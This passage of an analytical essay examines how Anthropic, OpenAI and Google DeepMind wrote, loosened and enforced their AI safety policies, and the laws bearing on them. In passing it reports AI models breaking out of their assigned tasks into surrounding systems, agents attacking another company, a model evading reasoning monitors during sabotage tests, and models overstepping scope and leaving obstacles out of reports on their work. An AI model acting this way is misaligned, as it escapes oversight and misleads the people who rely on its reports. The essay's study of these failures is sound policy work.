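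OpenAI reverses the burden of proof, so its safeguards apply unless it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a model with a comparable dangerous capability and without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements, but only if it judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In Fortune's (2025) summary, OpenAI would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

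A strict manager at OpenAI would wait until a competitor's model was on sale and outsiders had tested its safeguards. A looser one might rely on the competitor's announcement and decide that "meaningfully" allows any increase too small to measure. This clause is tighter than Anthropic's in that using it requires a public statement that outsiders can check against the competitor's product. But it is weaker in that OpenAI has to do only slightly better than its most careless competitor, even if that company has no rules and releases an almost unprotected model.

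Google DeepMind was less specific. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it presented some measures as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not list conditions it would have to meet before declining to adopt the measures for that reason.

### Who can rewrite the rule

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate, and together they propose changes to the policy. The officer also interprets the policy and receives reports of violations. This arrangement is a risk if restraint bias is most likely where the same few people write a rule and decide whether it applies.

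Anthropic has added several checks. Staff can report a suspected breach to an executive who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about the officer's conduct go to a board member. At least 200 employees see each Risk Report without redactions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review and must approve the reviewers, but the board only has to consult the trust before changing the policy.

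Anthropic's policy requires no delay between a change and its use, only that the company publish a new version by the day it takes effect. With the board's agreement, Anthropic could change a threshold and release a model under the new wording the same day. It revised the clause on automated research in April and again in July 2026, when it specified that progress at a constant or slowing pace would not count, even if AI was making that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic explained that the clause is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement and had been difficult to put into practice. That is a reasonable motive, and no sign has emerged that the company changed the wording to get a particular model through. Still, a notice period of a month or two would protect against that possibility with little downside.

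At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations about models and about changes to the framework. Company leaders accept or reject these recommendations, and a committee of directors oversees the leaders. In its November post, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the committee. This wording leaves it unclear which decisions the group has to review.

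Google DeepMind published its first framework in May 2024 and has replaced it three times since. According to an independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), the latest update is the only one the company published without a press release.

If Anthropic breaks its own policy, it has to investigate, correct the problem and tell the board about any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. Under the policy, it "may" also tell the public. About once a year, it pays an outside firm to check whether it followed its main procedures. Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months, so the firm can find that one came out late, but it can't rule that the company should have judged the risk to be higher.

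The outside reviews of Risk Reports do address that judgment, but they are advisory. Unless the trust asks for one, the policy requires a review only when a report covers a highly capable model and withholds information that an outside safety researcher would consider important. Anthropic also kept the right to redact non-public information from METR's review, though METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. In a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the company "redacted a lot" and that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details would be commercially damaging and could help other developers go faster.

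### The companies' reasons and the outside verdicts

Anthropic's main reason for leaving parts of its policy open is that risk depends on what every developer does. It argues that if one company pauses while others carry on with weak safeguards, the least careful developers will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. It admits that this has not happened yet. It also argues that nobody can specify in advance which tests or safeguards future models will need, and that fixed lists of controls had proven too rigid. Anthropic (2026) reported on its policy page that after the first year it had found minor lapses, including a round of tests finished three days late. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and doubled the interval between tests.

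OpenAI gives a similar reason for its clause on competitors, saying that a rival's unprotected model would raise global risk and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that some protections have much less value to society if only one company adopts them.

The argument that a safeguard is of little use when competitors lack it works well for some safeguards and poorly for others. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's model, blocking the same help in one's own model achieves little. But if the competitor's model is less capable than rumoured, or refuses more often, the safeguard still reduces the risk. And if several companies each justify a weak rule by pointing to the others, they can all end up relying on each other's weak rules as justification, even if every company is honest.

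Independent assessments of the texts are mixed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, found version 2 clearer than the original about how tests and safeguards fit together. But it noted that OpenAI generally does not state how sure it must be that a safeguard works, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability, on the grounds that such risks did not meet its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz (2025), in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reason unconvincing. Dropping a category quietly loosens a policy, because the company no longer has a threshold there to break.

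The 2026 analysis of Google DeepMind's framework described its new capability levels and stricter security standard as improvements. It found the new section on governance thin and the framework still reliant on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covered twelve developers by 2025, described the companies as intending to explore oversight by boards or third parties, which is well short of having it.

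Anthropic agrees that this is the weak point. It writes that the best way to carry out its industry recommendations would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

### Force from outside

Some of that force now comes from law. Of the main instruments, listed in the table, the first two are statutes, and the EU's code is voluntary but backed by a statute.

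| Instrument | What it requires | From when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU code of practice | Assess severe risks, reduce them and report to the EU's AI Office | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
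| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed 29 September 2026 | None |

California's law applies its strictest rules to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company must write its own safety framework, publish it and comply with it, and the state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

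SB 53 leaves the company to write its own framework, so if the framework gives the chief executive discretion, using that discretion is compliance. A company therefore has a reason to promise less in the document that the state enforces than in the one it shows the public. Anthropic says in its scaling policy that it handles legal requirements such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, calls its compliance framework weaker than the scaling policy and says it contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally.

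OpenAI made the same separation in May 2026, when it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the Californian law and the EU code. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. If those practices appear only in the Preparedness Framework, a regulator would probably find them harder to enforce than the ones in the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

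New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, published by the legal news site Mondaq in April 2026.

The EU's code goes further in that developers who sign it, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have, undertake to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its severe risks to be acceptable. They still make that judgment themselves, but the AI Office can examine their reasoning and fine companies that break the underlying AI Act. For a company with annual sales of 20 billion dollars, the maximum European fine would be 600 million dollars, compared with 1 million dollars, or 0.005% of sales, for one Californian violation. A million-dollar penalty is unlikely to change a decision about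 a major release. Similarly, the extra two euros that separated Nordgren's two groups of men added almost nothing to what they already stood to lose.

The White House accord has no legal force. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) that President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had signed it. An outside auditor could still matter if the companies let it publish its findings.

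None of the American instruments requires a developer to hold back a model that fails the developer's own test. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back when something looks wrong. He then proposes principles for legislation.

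Securities law, which is much older, may already have had some effect. Anthropic announced in a prospectus for selling shares that it had met its threshold, and investors can sue over material misstatements or omissions in a prospectus. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. He also found that an earlier version of the prospectus had warned that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, the company added that this had already occurred.

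## What happened when AI safety policies became costly to keep

Anthropic and OpenAI have each approached a threshold in their safety policies with a valuable model waiting. Anthropic twice responded by changing its policy. OpenAI once delayed parts of the work on a model for a few weeks before releasing it. It later held back another model, although its policy did not clearly require it to.

When a company loosens a promise, its managers may have overestimated how much they would be willing to give up to keep it. They may instead have learned something that would have changed anyone's mind, or they may never have meant the promise to bind them. Records of what they expected when they made the promise would often show which explanation is right, but companies have published very few.

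### Anthropic narrows a security standard

In early 2025, Anthropic's policy required it to apply a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to any model that reached certain thresholds, or that it couldn't show to be well below them. One threshold concerned help with chemical and biological weapons. ASL-3 included protecting the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who has them can run the model without the company's safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic had published non-binding plans for protecting the weights, including a programme against insider threats and an end to standing access to them.

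By May 2025 Claude Opus 4 was nearly ready for release, and Anthropic could not rule out that it needed ASL-3. On 14 May the company issued version 2.2 of its policy, which changed a footnote about employees who might steal the weights. The old wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats the standard had to withstand. The new wording excluded insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised.

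| Employee who tries to steal the weights | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither sophisticated nor working for a state | Covered | Covered |
| Sophisticated, acting alone | Covered | Excluded |
| Working for a state, not highly sophisticated | Covered | Excluded |
| Highly sophisticated and working for a state | Excluded | Excluded |

Eight days later, on 22 May, Anthropic released Opus 4 and announced that it had switched on ASL-3.

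Anthropic called the change a "minor revision". It described the standard in its announcement as suitable against sophisticated attackers who don't work for a state, which is a reason to exclude spies but not a skilled employee acting alone. Critics objected that a company shouldn't weaken a requirement just before it has to meet it. The new wording also excluded the threat from employees with access to the systems that process the weights, and outsiders didn't know how many people had that access.

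Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had also removed an older promise from its policy. In 2023 the company had promised to define the next safety level, ASL-4, by the time a model reached ASL-3. It released Opus 4 without having published that definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. The policy's version history page did not flag the removal, though a marked-up copy linked from that page did.

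The promise to define each level before reaching the one below was useful because it required Anthropic to write its rules before they restricted its work. Without that promise, Anthropic could put off deciding the next rule until it was already under pressure.

Anthropic clearly cared about complying with the text of its policy, since otherwise it would have had no need to amend a footnote. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also explains that the company began work on the standard before any of its models required it. That leaves overconfidence or new facts as explanations for the narrower footnote. Anthropic published no evidence that insiders had become less dangerous that spring, but its engineers may have learned how hard it is to guard the weights against people who need them for their work. Most likely, the company had promised more security than it could deliver,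 or demonstrate, by the release date.

Two internal documents could test this. One is any assessment from early 2025 of whether Anthropic met the old wording. If Anthropic did, the change didn't remove a requirement the company was failing to meet. The other is the first proposal to change the footnote. A proposal made after a security study would suggest that the company had learned something, while one made after a launch date was set would suggest pressure.

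### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Williams and Freund write that the central promise of Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was to pause development and deployment if the company couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The pledge remained in version 2.2, from May 2025, where Anthropic began by calling the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

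The pressure came from the models' progress in AI research. One threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher, and a company whose model crossed it would have to make a detailed case that the model was not pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed this threshold. But it added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised when it launched its previous model.

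Two weeks later, on 24 February, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause in favor of promises to delay that depend largely on what competitors do. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses*.

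According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the reasons were "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic's own announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which has the same title as Karnofsky's essay, also lists what the old policy achieved. Like Karnofsky, the company credits the policy with stronger defences. It also says that ASL-3 proved feasible and that other developers adopted similar policies. These achievements all concern the level that Anthropic reached.

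Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to the essay *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The dispute was still going on in October, when Nathan Calvin put the new policy on a list of Anthropic's retreats. Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including a delay to its model Claude Mythos, aggressive filtering of biological content and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who reported the exchange, agreed that the sacrifices were substantial but thought that other considerations had forced several of them. Amodei's list is good evidence that Anthropic will make sacrifices it chooses at the time, but weaker evidence about whether it will make one it promised years earlier.

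Anthropic publicly described the difficulty of interpreting the tests before the rewrite, so it didn't invent that reason as an excuse. That makes it better evidence that the company had learned something than competition or weak regulation is. Karnofsky said he always expected revisions, which suggests that at least one person behind the idea never regarded the pledge as permanent. Still, nothing in the May 2025 wording would have given a reader reason to expect the pledge to be dropped within nine months.

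Anthropic also dropped the pledge before any AI model had forced it to choose between pausing and breaking its word. In theoretical models of commitment, the overconfident smoker finds out at the party that his penalty is too small. Anthropic's leaders seem to have realized beforehand that theirs was too small, so they were no longer naive about the pledge when they dropped it. They could have raised the penalty, but they chose to promise less.

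Anthropic would probably have faced the choice before the end of the year. Since March 2025 its old policy had included a higher threshold for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress, and in November 2026 it announced that it had met a threshold with much the same purpose. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of Financial Times reporting, notes that the announcement came just before the company's stock-market listing. Under the old pledge, Anthropic might have had to pause while it was selling shares, unless that prospect had changed its judgment about whether it had met the threshold.

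The missing evidence is how likely the drafters thought it, in 2023, that the company would pause if the policy required it.

### OpenAI's first model at the Critical level

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and called it a "living document". In version 2, from April 2025, OpenAI promised that if a model reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, it would "halt further development" until it had specified matching safeguards and security controls, which it had not yet done. It also wrote, "we expect to further update this Preparedness Framework before reaching such a level".

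On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before. Stopping would be expensive because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for business customers, and a delay would hold up both a product and the research that depended on it.

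OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet new security requirements and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the right safeguards were in place. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold and that the company was moving safety research to the more secure systems first. On 1 September, OpenAI declared that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

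| What OpenAI undertook in April 2025 | What it did in August and September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halt development until it has specified Critical-level standards | Paused the Astra work that fell short of new controls and continued the rest while still defining them |
| Apply safeguards during development, whatever the release plans | Isolated training systems and monitored all of Astra's tool use |
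| Release only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Concluded that they did, and restricted advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers |
| Expected to update the framework before any model reached the level | Announced a rewrite on 18 August and released Astra under the old version |

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt depends on what counts as specifying a standard. If it was enough to write security requirements and apply them to each piece of work, the promise allowed the work that continued. But by its own account, OpenAI defined the requirements over weeks while some of Astra's training and testing went on. A strict reading of the promise would have required stopping everything until the standard was written.

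OpenAI's main reason for releasing Astra was that the model's protections had improved. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in tests designed to trick it, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried 56% of the time to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving its assigned task, while Astra never did.

OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) also admitted that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that text and could sometimes evade the monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. The framework did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard works, as AI Lab Watch had complained in 2025, so outsiders could not tell whether Astra had passed.

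OpenAI's recorded forecast was wrong. Sixteen months after making it, the company had a Critical model and no updated framework. The July attack on Hugging Face and Astra's rapid improvement were new facts, and they probably made the company stricter. But the company had misjudged its own diligence in a task it controlled, much like people who wrongly expect to finish an assignment early.

A critic could also argue that the promise to halt never bound OpenAI to much, since the company could end the halt by writing a document. The Safety Advisory Group's August recommendations would help readers judge this argument, especially if the company's leaders overruled any of them. A list of the Astra work that ran between 7 August and the date the new requirements were complete would also help.

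### Pauses that OpenAI's policy did not clearly require

OpenAI's restraint in the summer and autumn of 2026 went beyond Astra. Its framework required it to control the risk from its most capable models, but not to stop training after a security incident or to withhold a model for being disobedient. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman appeals to a broader promise, saying the company had always said it would act if its models' capabilities outran its work on safety.

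After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. In September, after further incidents, it paused training of its most capable models again. Late that month it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been expected in October according to Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

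OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays", and that monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company later said that it had accepted competitive losses by pausing in September. It called for shared safety thresholds so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. These are the company's own claims, and it has published no figure for the losses.

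According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said GPT-6.1 Astra was not as good as the company wanted at staying within its authorised scope or telling users what work it had done. OpenAI resumed training after cutting the models off from the internet, and on 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, a few days before Anthropic's stock-market debut.

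The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, had a similar problem. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that it left obstacles out of descriptions of its work more often than GPT-6 Astra did. It was also easier to talk out of its rules in early tests, so OpenAI adjusted what it would refuse. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), credited OpenAI with reporting this plainly but doubted that its safeguards would be enough when they mattered most. OpenAI may still have been right to release GPT-6.2 Astra, since GPT-6.1 Astra could have been much worse. The company has not published a comparison of the two.

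Given restraint bias, we would expect a company with this much discretion to give in, and OpenAI didn't, at least for several weeks. But its managers were also under pressure not to give in. They had just learned that their own agents had attacked another company, and regulators and the press were watching. Loewenstein counts fear among the states that people cannot imagine while calm, so a frightened manager may be more careful than she would have predicted. The pauses may therefore show how managers behave soon after an accident, and be poor evidence of how they would behave after a quiet year.

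Events in the weeks before the incident are more consistent with overconfidence. OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored every training run that used tools, because it had concentrated on the runs it considered most dangerous. But this was a mistake about the models and the systems that contained them, and it doesn't show that managers overestimated their own willpower.

The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra would be easier to judge if OpenAI published the standard the model failed. If the company set a pass mark for staying within scope before the tests, a rule held under pressure. If managers instead looked at the results and decided the model hadn't done well enough, the credit belongs to their judgment that week, and other managers might have decided differently.

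### Cases since October 2026

After Astra, OpenAI quickly released models at the Critical level. On 27 October Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Terra to all subscribers on several paid plans, at half the price of its predecessor. OpenAI gave copying invoices into accounting software as an example of what Terra could be used for. On 5 November the company gave selected security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's researchers had used that model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical.

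OpenAI released at least four more models at the Critical level within eleven weeks of the first. This is consistent with its policy, which required a halt only until adequate safeguards existed, and Terra carries the protections OpenAI built for Astra. It also means the designation no longer slows anything down by itself. Critical was the highest level in the framework, so a model far more dangerous than Astra would trigger no new requirement unless OpenAI writes one.

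Anthropic then slowed down without a rule that clearly obliged it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed training its next generation of models from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the delay will last at least six weeks and give the company time to improve its protection of model weights and its work on alignment, meaning how reliably models act as their developers intend. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

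Reports differ on what Anthropic paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Mathur describes a delay to pre-training, the first stage in making a model. Such a delay would not affect products already on sale or nearly finished.

Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry whose leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have minded. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the newly listed shares rose 8% to $99, though they could have risen for other reasons. Anthropic was also under pressure to look careful, because the Future of Life Institute had just condemned it for racing towards self-improving AI. If caution pleases investors and quiets critics, a company needs less willpower to be cautious.

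Anthropic narrowed its promise to protect the weights in the May 2025 footnote. Eighteen months later, it chose to delay for six weeks or more to protect them better. Managers may care a lot about a safeguard and still resist an obligation to have it by a certain date.

### What Anthropic's revisions loosened and tightened

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times since 2023 and keeps a public log of the changes, while OpenAI has replaced its framework once. The table's last column is a judgment about the main changes, and a reader could dispute some entries.

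| Version | Took effect | Main changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Doubled the interval between tests; dropped the promise to define the next level early | Looser on both points |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; split the threshold for AI research in two | Stricter at levels no model had reached |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded more kinds of insider from the security standard | Looser at the level about to apply |
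| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the pledge to pause; added Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals | Looser on pausing, stricter on disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the threshold for AI research; stated that the company remains free to pause | Little change |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter on oversight |
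| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons | Unclear |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Excluded steady or slowing progress from the threshold for AI research | Looser |

Anthropic mostly tightened rules that were easy to follow, either because no model had reached the relevant level or because they concerned reports and reviewers. It loosened rules that would soon have taken time, required security work or blocked a release. The clearest example is versions 2.1 and 2.2 of its policy. In March 2025 the company added requirements for levels its models were far from reaching, and six weeks later it reduced the requirements for the level it was about to reach.

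People who plan while calm would correct the nearest requirement first, but so would careful engineers, because they learn most about a requirement when they try to meet it. A requirement that nobody has tried to meet will look fine. The pattern would be stronger evidence of bias if every correction had loosened the rules, but Anthropic responded to lapses in its policy's first year by planning better tracking of its own compliance as well as more flexibility.

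### The record and the two predicted faults

An overconfident company could promise too much, or it could do too little to bind itself to its promises. The record fits the first error better. Anthropic twice scaled back a demanding promise as the capability it concerned came closer. OpenAI had promised to halt development until a standard was in place, but it had not written the standard when it needed one. In each case, the company had difficulty because the work took longer than its policy allowed for.

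The evidence on weak safeguards against changing these policies is harder to interpret because the companies rarely had to override them. Anthropic needed its board's approval to change its policy and got it, but the directors may have given way to pressure or simply agreed with the change. OpenAI could release itself from its promise to halt. Neither company needed permission from an outside body that could refuse, so we don't know how either would have acted against a stronger obstacle.

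No public account describes managers who sincerely expected to hold a model back and then found that they could not, which would be the clearest sign of restraint bias. In the available accounts, people say they expected revisions, misjudged the engineering or doubted the value of pausing while others continued. These explanations may be accurate, but people tend to leave out the pressure they were under when they explain past lapses, and executives have further reasons not to describe a decision as a failure of nerve.

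The voluntary delays count against a simple version of the argument, that companies with discretion always use it to continue. But the delays lasted between two weeks and about two months, and the two leading companies slowed down in the same few months, which reduced how much each could lose to the other. Neither company has faced the much harder test of delaying for a year while a competitor continued.

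Better evidence may come from the forecasts Anthropic has begun to publish. In February 2026 it said it had "moderate confidence" that it would build an automated system for testing its safeguards, and it finished the system ahead of schedule. By April it had met two other goals on the same roadmap. These results suggest that the company is no longer too optimistic about its safety work, or that it now sets easier goals. Percentages would be more useful than phrases such as "moderate confidence".

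This evidence concerns two companies and a handful of episodes, several of which influenced one another. Most of the facts come from the companies, which decided what to publish and when. Outsiders can see an amended policy or an announced pause, but they seldom see managers decide that a model falls just short of a threshold. Such a decision would leave the policy unchanged and delay nothing, and the company might mention it in one sentence of a long report. The judgment about Claude Opus 4.6 is one of the few that came with an admission of doubt, and Anthropic replaced the relevant rule two weeks later.
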